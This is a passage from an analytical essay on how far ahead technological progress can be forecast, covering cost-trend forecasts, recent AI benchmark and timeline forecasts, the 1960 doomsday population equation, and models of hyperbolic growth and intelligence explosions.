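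To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond picked a past year, used only the five most recent yearly changes up to then, and forecast a technology's cost up to 20 years ahead. They did this 6,391 times, for every technology and starting year the data allowed. The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could explain the difference by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

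They then forecast the future cost of solar panels. A panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and costs had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Using 33 years of data, their method gives a middle estimate for 2030 of about 15 cents in 2013 money. It gives about a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5 percent chance that it will be higher than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels wholesale for around ten cents a watt, well below the middle estimate for that year but still within the forecast range.

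The formula doesn't include the calendar year, so if a technology keeps the same μ and K, a ten-year forecast made in 1950 should be about as good as one made in 2010. Farmer and Lafond pooled forecasts from all dates, so they did not test this assumption decade by decade, but they did test something close to it. If rates of progress had been changing a lot, short histories would have given better forecasts than long ones, because the older data would have been misleading. Instead, the errors shrank as they increased the history from 4 years to 16, by roughly the amount expected if the rates were constant. This is evidence against a shrinking horizon for steady cost trends.

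There is a complication, which is that faster technologies are noisier. Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Suppose we say that foresight fails once the typical forecast (one standard deviation) is wrong by a factor of two. With 16 years of history, their formulas then give these horizons:

| Yearly fall in cost | Horizon | Total improvement over that time |
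|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 28 years | 4.1 times |
| About 10% | 15 years | 4.4 times |
| About 39% (transistors) | 2 years | 2.6 times |

The horizon for transistors is much shorter in years than the horizon for a typical chemical, but both technologies improve by a similar factor, between two and a half and four and a half, before predictions fail. Measuring the horizon by progress is close to using the relative measure of change, though people's horizons could still shrink if they came to depend on technologies that improve faster.

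Like adoption lags, the method only covers things that already exist. A forecaster in 1980 could have used it to estimate the price of transistors in 1995, but not to predict the Web.

### Forecasts of AI, 2021 to 2025

AI should have the shortest predictable horizon of any technology, because it has progressed so fast. In August 2021, forecasters working for the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best program at the time solved 6.9 percent of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. A Google model reached 50.3 percent in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had predicted.

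The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022. One question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave it a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, with a median date of 2035. Experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance by 2025, with a median date of 2030. Systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025.

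Both groups expected the event and put it years too late. Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil had mostly made the opposite mistake.

By 2025 forecasters had become more optimistic, and some overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenues of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

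The mathematics forecast for 2022 and the software forecast for 2025 were both made about a year ahead, so their errors can be roughly compared. Odds (right answers for every wrong one) are a better scale for this than percentages, because a score can't go above 100%. In odds, the first forecast was off by a factor of seven and the second by a factor of 1.7. If the predictable horizon were shrinking, we would expect the later forecast to have the larger error, but two questions are too few to settle this. The earlier forecasters were also unlucky, since Google's result came out in the month they were asked about.

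Lifland and Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, were grading their own work. In April 2025 they and others had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including personal assistants that book and buy things but win few regular users, and coding agents that were starting to change programming. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

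If progress goes at 65 percent of the expected pace, a development forecast for one year ahead arrives about six months late, and one forecast for two years ahead arrives about 13 months late. The error grows in proportion to the lead time, as it does in Farmer and Lafond's model when the forecaster has the wrong rate.

The rate is also the main difficulty in forecasts based on the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can finish half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could manage tasks of about an hour. By the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out, nine months after that model, the seven-month trend gives 2.4 hours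 and the four-month trend gives 4.7 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was about 4.8 hours.

The shorter history gave the better forecast, unlike in Farmer and Lafond's study of 53 technologies. This suggests that the rate had really changed, but METR's margin of error, from under two hours to over twenty, was wide enough to include both forecasts.

We could forecast task length well and still not know when AI could replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upward, which leads to very different predictions.

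### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in both directions. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029, well after the date in the scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines and said it felt somewhat more confident.

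Less than three months later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the AI company Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that METR used a score that combines many tests. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 they had been gaining about 29, which is 1.9 times the old rate. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. Eighty percent of the additional 0.9 is 0.72, so by that guess AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate.

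Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, admitted that in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

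The surprise was partly about the present, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for a horizon of under three months. The speed-up had begun ten months before the August forecast, inside a company that the forecasters could not see into. They had failed to measure something that was already happening, which is easier to fix than a failure to foresee. The size of the surprise also depends on assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR varied these and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. At 1.1, AI would have added only about 8 percent to the speed, leaving little for the August model to explain.

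The older forecast did better here than the newer one. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up of November 2026 came five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted, so the scenario had placed it around April 2027. *AI 2027*, written in April 2025, had therefore described what would happen about two years ahead and missed the date by five months. The forecasters then spent a year and a half collecting evidence, some of which led them away from that forecast.

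*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other forecasters who revised their dates after the METR report, along with many sceptics who didn't. When so many people rely on one measurement, their forecasts can all be wrong at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how far ahead anyone can predict.

The group's current forecasts still differ by more than a year, depending on the method. Extending recent trends puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, whereas the group's main model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, puts it in February 2027. A disagreement of that length also spans more AI progress than it used to. A forecaster whose date is six months out is wrong about the state of AI by 7.5 points if progress is 15 points a year, and by 14.5 points if it is 29 points a year.

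## Has growth followed an exponential or a curve with an end date?

Kelly's argument holds only if technology has grown by about the same percentage every year, because each era looks like its neighbours only on an exponential curve. Nobody has measured technology over thousands of years, but historians have estimated population and economic output, which both depend on it. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. Better tools and crops fed more people without making them much richer, so population is a fair proxy for technology for most of history.

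Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected estimates of world population going back a million years. They imply these doubling times:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | Under 0.001% | Over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39% | 180 years |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 120 years |
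| 1900–1960 | 1.0% | 67 years |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |

World output hasn't followed a single exponential either. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. That is about 15.5 doublings in 12,000 years, or one every 780 years on average, but the latest took only 19 years.

A single exponential therefore describes the whole record poorly. The obvious alternative is a hyperbola, and the best-known attempt to fit one gave an end date of November 2026.

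### A date for doomsday

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might play better, in which case the growth rate would rise with the population.

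Write N for the population, and suppose that it grows like this:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

Dividing by N gives the growth rate, aN^k. If k is 0, growth is exponential. If k is 1, a population twice as large has twice the growth rate. To find where the curve leads, move everything containing N to one side and integrate from a starting population N0:

1/N0^k − 1/N^k = kat

As time passes, 1/N^k falls at a steady pace. When it reaches zero, N is infinite, and that happens at time

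t* = 1/(kaN0^k)

Since aN0^k is the growth rate at the start, the number of years left is 1 divided by the product of k and the current growth rate. With k equal to 1, a population growing by 1 percent a year has 100 years left, and one growing by 2 percent has 50. As in Moravec's equation, any k above zero gives an end date, and a smaller k makes that date later.

Von Foerster and his colleagues found 24 population estimates that they considered independent, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was:

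N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the notation above, k is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The end date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which put it between mid-2021 and mid-2032. The exact day was a joke. Von Foerster was born on 13 November, according to Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted date, 2026.87, already fell in mid-November, so it needed little adjustment.

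The paper also runs its formula backwards as a joke. This gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### How early could anyone have known?

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. If the end date really could have been predicted that early, that would be strong evidence that the curve describes history.

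Kremer's figures allow a rough check. When k is 1, the population multiplied by the number of years left is always the same, so any two population figures are enough to fix an end date. With 900 million people in 1800 and 1,625 million in 1900, for example, the date comes out as 2024. Here are the results to the nearest decade, using a United Nations estimate for 2020:

| Period used | Implied end date |
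|---|---|
| 2000–1000 BC | AD 170 |
| AD 1–1000 | 2790 |
| 1000–1500 | 2330 |
| 1500–1700 | 2160 |
| 1700–1800 | 2010 |
| 1800–1900 | 2020 |
| 1900–1960 | 2030 |
| 1960–1990 | 2030 |
| 1990–2020 | 2080 |

From 1700 to 1990 the dates agree well, so the claim about Napoleon holds up, but the earlier dates vary widely. In Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander wrote that even an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite output around the early 21st century, and that the predicted date never moved by more than a century or two. His claim concerned output, but before 1800 output mostly followed population. Using these population figures, the Egyptian would have predicted a date in the second century AD.

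### When the formula failed

The formula did well for a surprisingly long time after 1960:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise says the formula was right until the 1990s. Alexander, however, says population left the hyperbolic path in 1961.

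They disagree because they use different measures, the population's growth rate and its total size. Hyperbolic growth requires a rate that keeps rising, but the actual rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, according to Roodman. The formula required 1.5 percent in 1960, 1.9 percent by 1975 and 3.7 percent by 2000. Actual growth fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but population was already larger than the formula predicted, so the total didn't fall below the prediction for another twenty years. Someone who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure about 25 years after the growth rate peaked.

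The formula would have failed soon anyway, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. The fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century grew by about 4 percent a year, and for the formula to hold, the whole world would have had to match them by 2002. In fact, people began having fewer children as they became richer, which demographers call the demographic transition. Von Foerster and his colleagues had ended their paper by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep the population constant by holding families to just over two children, though they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The world average has since fallen from about five children per woman to a little over two, mostly because parents chose smaller families, although China imposed limits by law.

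Some readers at the time took the prediction at face value. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called von Foerster the latest to "cry extinction of the human race". As the date approached in 2026, *Science* published Birchenall's reflection on the paper. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that Birchenall covers the model's originality, successes and eventual failure, but misses that the authors were being tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks the real subject was how a population might come to regulate itself. The original paper's closing pages support this, though its authors were also plainly worried about population growth. The day before the predicted doomsday, the BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart about the paper. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, describes what she sees as its main insight, that people, unlike bacteria, can think of ways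 around a shortage.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer turned that insight into an economic model. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of having a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and technology will improve twice as fast. As long as people live near subsistence, better technology feeds a larger population, which then has more ideas. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the population, which is the equation above with k equal to 1.

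He tested this on 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. The annual growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. Putting that figure and the 1960 population of 3.0 billion into the formula for t* gives an end date of 2023. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, though only 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight.

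Anything else that sped up over time could produce the same correlation, so Kremer also looked for a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several parts of the world off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have pulled ahead. By about 1500 they had:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² |
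|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

Their levels of technology fell in the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmanians had neither and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. This evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, since the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

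Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration had to end. Technology can eventually improve faster than people can multiply. Income per head then rises, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children, which ends the feedback that drove the hyperbola. Alexander similarly argues that the doubling time of world output fell for thousands of years, then stopped falling around 1960 because extra money no longer turned into extra people who could have ideas. Industry had increased output with machines, but "tractors can't invent things". He adds that AI might restore the feedback if it could do research.

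### A series of steps

A hyperbola represents all of history as one smooth acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the record could equally be a series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant growth, each much faster than the last.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to fit a series of exponentials to two million years of world output. His May 2000 revision offered two versions. The first adds four exponentials, as if separate economies were growing side by side, and the largest dominates at any given time. The second uses three but lets an old mode and a new one help or replace each other, so the transition between them can be gradual.

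| Mode | Doubling time (four modes) | Dominant from | Doubling time (three modes) | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The four-mode version missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, while the best hyperbola, which had an end date of 2004, missed by 10 percent. The four-mode version had an advantage because Hanson could adjust eight numbers to fit it, compared with three for a hyperbola. In a fairer test, he used only data up to 1900, and the four-mode version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century. It actually grew 37-fold.

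Hanson nevertheless preferred the three-mode version, which has done worse. On the same test it predicted only 22-fold growth. It also implies that by 2020 output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years, with the doubling time still falling toward 6.3 years. By Roodman's figures, the latest doubling took 19 years.

In Hanson's three-mode version, the economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. He forecasts that if another mode brings a similar jump, the world economy will double about every one to two weeks. His estimates of when that might happen range from 1976, already past when he wrote, to 2120. He had only two or three earlier transitions to go on, so neither the speed nor the date deserves much confidence.

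### One curve with luck added

Roodman returned to the single curve but added chance. In his model, growth tends to speed up as output rises, while random shocks such as plagues and wars disrupt it. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC and then ran it thousands of times. In runs starting from 2019, the median year in which output reached infinity was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In runs starting from 10,000 BC, the median was 1527, and some runs reached infinity thousands of years earlier or later.

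His best fit puts k at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by nearly half. With Kremer's value, the growth rate would have doubled. Both values imply a curve with an end date, though the date depends on which value is used.

Roodman also checked whether the Industrial Revolution could have been chance variation around a smooth curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to simulate output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. It was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913, even though the model by then included the earlier surprises. Three such results in a row suggest a real break. Since 1990, output has instead been low relative to the simulations four times.

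The slowdown is easier to see in growth rates than in levels. Roodman's fitted curve closely matches the actual level of output in 2019. But a curve with his value of k that ends in 2047 should have been growing by about 6.4 percent a year in 2019, while actual growth since 2000 averaged 3.7 percent. As with the doomsday formula, the total stayed close to the curve even after its growth rate had dropped below the curve's.

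### How good are the old numbers?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind these models and found "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend thousands of years old.

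A small error in a population estimate can make the early acceleration disappear. Kremer puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 percent afterward. If the true figure for AD 1 was one and a half times as large, growth would have slowed from 0.042 percent a year to 0.034 percent.

The models also share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kremer took his population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces how other series came to use the same estimates. The economist Brad De Long based his history of world output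 on Kremer's population figures. Hanson used De Long's series, as does AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

Paul Christiano, who had helped Alexander with his essay, accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. But he pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the one period with decent data, and that three clean exponentials fit that period very poorly. He also thought that needing fewer adjustable numbers counted somewhat in favor of a single curve.

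Both men could be right about their own periods. The end dates calculated earlier stabilise only after 1700, when the estimates improve. But three centuries of steady acceleration could be either the approach to an end date or a slow change from one growth rate to another. The slowdown since the 1960s favours the second reading.

### Two percent a year

The best evidence for the process view comes from a shorter record. In the United States, output per head has grown by about 2 percent a year since about 1870. The Great Depression and the Second World War pushed output far off that path, but it returned. At 2 percent, income doubles every 35 years and rises about 20-fold in 150 years. An American in 1910, 1950 or 1990 could look back 35 years to a country half as rich and forward to one twice as rich, which is the sameness that Kelly describes.

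The growth rate of world output has also been roughly constant since 1900, after a long-term rise, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* uses examples such as Moore's Law to argue that people should expect at least exponential growth by default.

Constant growth may depend on something else that keeps growing, however. Kremer discusses an equation proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which each advance makes the next one proportionally harder to find. If A is the level of technology, p is the number of people and φ is a number below 1, then:

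growth rate of A = gp / A^(1−φ)

As A rises, the right-hand side shrinks unless p rises too. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if population grows at a constant rate n, in which case technology grows at the rate n/(1 − φ). If φ is one half, population growth of 1 percent a year produces technological growth of 2 percent a year, and with a constant population technological growth slowly fades. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses such models to explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. In the same models, growth accelerates again if more output leads to more researchers.

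If that is right, growth was steady for 150 years because the number of people looking for ideas rose fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding them. The steady growth depended on that balance, so it isn't evidence of a general law of technology.

The balance did not exist in 1700. In the eighteenth century, world population grew by about 0.39 percent a year, and output grew only a little faster. At that rate, output would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 over Gulker's horizon of 100 years. At the 3.7 percent a year of 2000 to 2019, it grows that much in 11 years. If output is a reasonable guide to technology, then the horizon can shrink a great deal even on the relative measure. But for American income per head, the same calculation gives the same horizon in 1900 as in 2000.

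Gulker's comparison of 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000 therefore spans a change of growth mode. Economies grew at very different speeds before and after it, as the single-event view would predict. But the change has no clear date. The number of scientific journals had been doubling about every 15 years since 1750, at a time when the world economy took around a century to double, so something was growing at the industrial rate long before it affected the totals. The dates for industry's takeover in Hanson's two versions, fitted to the same data, differ by 117 years.

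## Can a smooth curve still contain a decisive moment?

The self-similarity proof shows only that an exponential curve has no special point of its own. Kelly's conclusion also requires that nothing else makes a particular date special, which is easier to doubt. The curve may cross an external threshold or reach a limit. Technology may also begin to speed up its own growth, and the curve would then no longer be a single exponential.

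### Thresholds

In Kurzweil's lily-pad story, the size of the lake determines when disaster comes, although the pads double at the same rate throughout. A threshold like this is fairly easy to date, because a forecaster who misjudged the lake's size by a factor of a thousand would be off by only about ten doublings.

Kurzweil made a forecast of this kind in his reply to Kelly, where he estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations a second to imitate every region of the human brain. The high estimate is a hundred times the low one. That difference is less than seven doublings, or less than seven years at the yearly doubling he had reported in 2001.

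A Japanese supercomputer passed 10^16 calculations a second in 2011, and life went on as before. Kurzweil had said that this figure covered only the hardware, and that the software would take a couple of decades. A change that needs several things at once can't happen until the last of them is ready, and no one could predict from the steady growth of computing power when the software would be.

Kurzweil's other example was the growth of the Arpanet into the Internet. He wrote that growth becomes explosive once it "reaches transformative levels", but he did not say what level that was for the Internet. At one doubling a year, ten years separate 10,000 nodes from 10 million. Scientists, booksellers and newspapers felt the change at different times, and it would be hard to defend any one year as decisive.

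This suggests a reply to the threshold argument. Suppose a technology has 100 uses, each of which becomes practical at a different level of performance, and performance doubles every two years. If the thresholds are spread evenly across ten doublings, about five uses become practical each year for 20 years, and no year stands out. If the thresholds all fall within one doubling, all 100 uses become practical within two years. The speed of growth matters as much as the spacing. If performance doubled every month, it would cross all the evenly spaced thresholds in ten months.

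Real thresholds are probably a mixture. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Chislenko observed that some problems need a certain amount of computing power and "then they are just solved", while others, such as weather forecasting, no longer seemed to benefit from more of it. Thresholds may also depend on each other. If AI became good enough to do most research, many other technologies could then cross their own thresholds at about the same time. The creation of Vinge's superhuman mind would be a threshold of this sort.

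### Growth that has to stop

The world economy cannot keep growing at its present rate for very long by the standards of human history. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky (2021) calculates that growth of 2 percent a year would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. On a high estimate of its mass, the Milky Way contains about 5 × 10^69 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's.

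Energy could run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or about tenfold every century. It would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500. A faster-growing economy would also reach the limit set by the number of atoms earlier. If it doubled every year, it could continue for at most about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, for at most 20.

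Karnofsky sees three main possibilities: growth slows to a stop, it explodes and soon reaches its limits, or a catastrophe ends it. In each case, the era of growth is an exception. It began a couple of hundred years ago, and even if it lasted until the economy ran out of atoms, it would be shorter than the time since people began farming.

He plots the same economic history twice on a log scale. The line that starts in 1950 is nearly straight, while the one that starts in 5000 BC bends sharply upward. The knee of an exponential disappears on a log scale, so this bend reflects a real change in the growth rate. His evidence on science is weaker. He notes that 553 of the 654 pages of Isaac Asimov's chronology of discovery cover the years after 1500, although the book starts in 4 million BC. But he admits that reference books may favor the recent past, a problem that lists of great milestones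 share.

The limits imply that growth at today's rate must end, but not that it will end soon. People in 1925 were 8,300 years from the atomic limit and people in 2025 were 8,200 years from it, a difference neither group would have noticed. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds to readers who told him, more or less, to call them in a few thousand years. He tries to imagine how an observer billions of years old would see the charts. To that observer, the present growth rate would have only just begun, and the whole era would be a moment. But the era would last more than a hundred human lifetimes, and Kelly could be right about nearly all of them.

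Some readers in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On* doubted that atoms limit the economy at all, and one found the connection between GDP and atoms "a bit obscure". People can pay more for a better song or medicine without using more matter. Karnofsky answers in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with deliberately wild assumptions. He supposes that the best second of somebody's life is worth as much as the world's current annual output, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having that year. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years.

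(Karnofsky gives 9,150 years, partly because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year. The slip hardly matters, because growth of 2 percent makes up a factor of ten in 116 years.)

By the same arithmetic, getting a million times more value out of each atom would extend 2 percent growth by only about 700 years. Karnofsky accepts that 10,000 more years of 2 percent growth are possible in theory, but he thinks a trend only a couple of centuries old is a poor reason to expect them. Another commenter on *This Can't Go On* had co-written a paper arguing that more fundamental limits apply even to growth far slower than 2 percent.

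If growth slows gradually towards a ceiling, as on the S-curves that Modis fits to history, then one date on the curve is special. Write A for the level of technology, K for the ceiling and g for the original growth rate. On the standard S-curve:

growth rate of A = g(1 − A/K)

At the midpoint, where A is half of its ceiling K, the growth rate has dropped to half its original value and is falling faster than at any other time. Unlike the knee, the midpoint doesn't depend on the chart's scale. But at an original growth rate of 2 percent a year, A takes about 220 years to climb from 10 percent of K to 90 percent, roughly as long as the industrial era so far.

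Chislenko suspected that people would always find some curve that seemed to be reaching its peak. He wrote that they had watched the population explosion until it slowed, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and by 1998 computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, and then forget that they were once just as excited about something else. AI may be the latest quantity in this series, but it could also do research, which would speed up its own growth and that of everything else.

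### A loop that speeds itself up

Good and Vinge both expected machines to design better machines. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how this could raise the growth rate in Charles Jones's model, where each advance makes the next one harder to find. When people do the research, better technology does little to increase their number. When AI does it, the amount of research labor is the available computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A. Every gain in efficiency is then like hiring more researchers. If the computing power stays the same, the result is:

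growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant. The number λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way. The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. If the values are swapped, every doubling lowers it by about 13 percent, and the explosion dies out.

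Hanson's 1998 objection to Vinge amounts to saying that β is large. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so an engineer that keeps making itself 1 percent smarter would usually find each step harder than the last, though some people imagine the task staying equally hard. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but the rise had not accelerated. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

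The last of these is his best example, because it is a real loop in which computers helped people design better computers. But people still did much of the work, and they did not get faster. A student who learns how to study still has the same brain, whereas Good's machine would replace itself with a better one.

Even if the growth rate does rise, there may be no end date. Ord sorts growth by f(A), the amount that A gains per unit of time when it has reached a given level:

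| f(A) | Growth over time | End date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Straight line | No |
| √A | Square of time | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Double exponential | No |
| A² | Hyperbolic | Yes |

A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time left until the end date. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the total is 1. For the other rows the total is infinite, so A grows without limit but is finite at every date. Economists usually write f(A) as a power of A, and under that assumption all growth faster than exponential has an end date. The fourth row shows that this isn't true for every f(A).

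Real research also takes place in rounds, and how quickly they shorten helps to decide whether there is an end date. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on computers twice as fast, they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The table compares his rounds with a case in which the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and the nth takes 1/n as long:

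| Rounds completed | Time taken, Solomonoff's rounds | Time taken, slower shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 100 | 4.0 years | 10.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0 years | 28.8 years |

Solomonoff's rounds never total more than four years, however many there are, so infinitely many fit into that time. In the last column, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no end date.

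Growth has an end date only if its rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If each round multiplied the level by 2^A but the nth round took 1/n of a year, growth would be extremely fast but have no end date. If the nth round took 1/n^1.01 of a year and added only 1/n to the level, growth would have an end date after about 100.6 years. A year before that date, the level would have risen by only about 460, so the curve would hardly look like an explosion.

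Ord doubts that rounds can shrink to nothing because of the kinds of round that AI research involves. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but improving the scaffold without changing the model soon stops helping.

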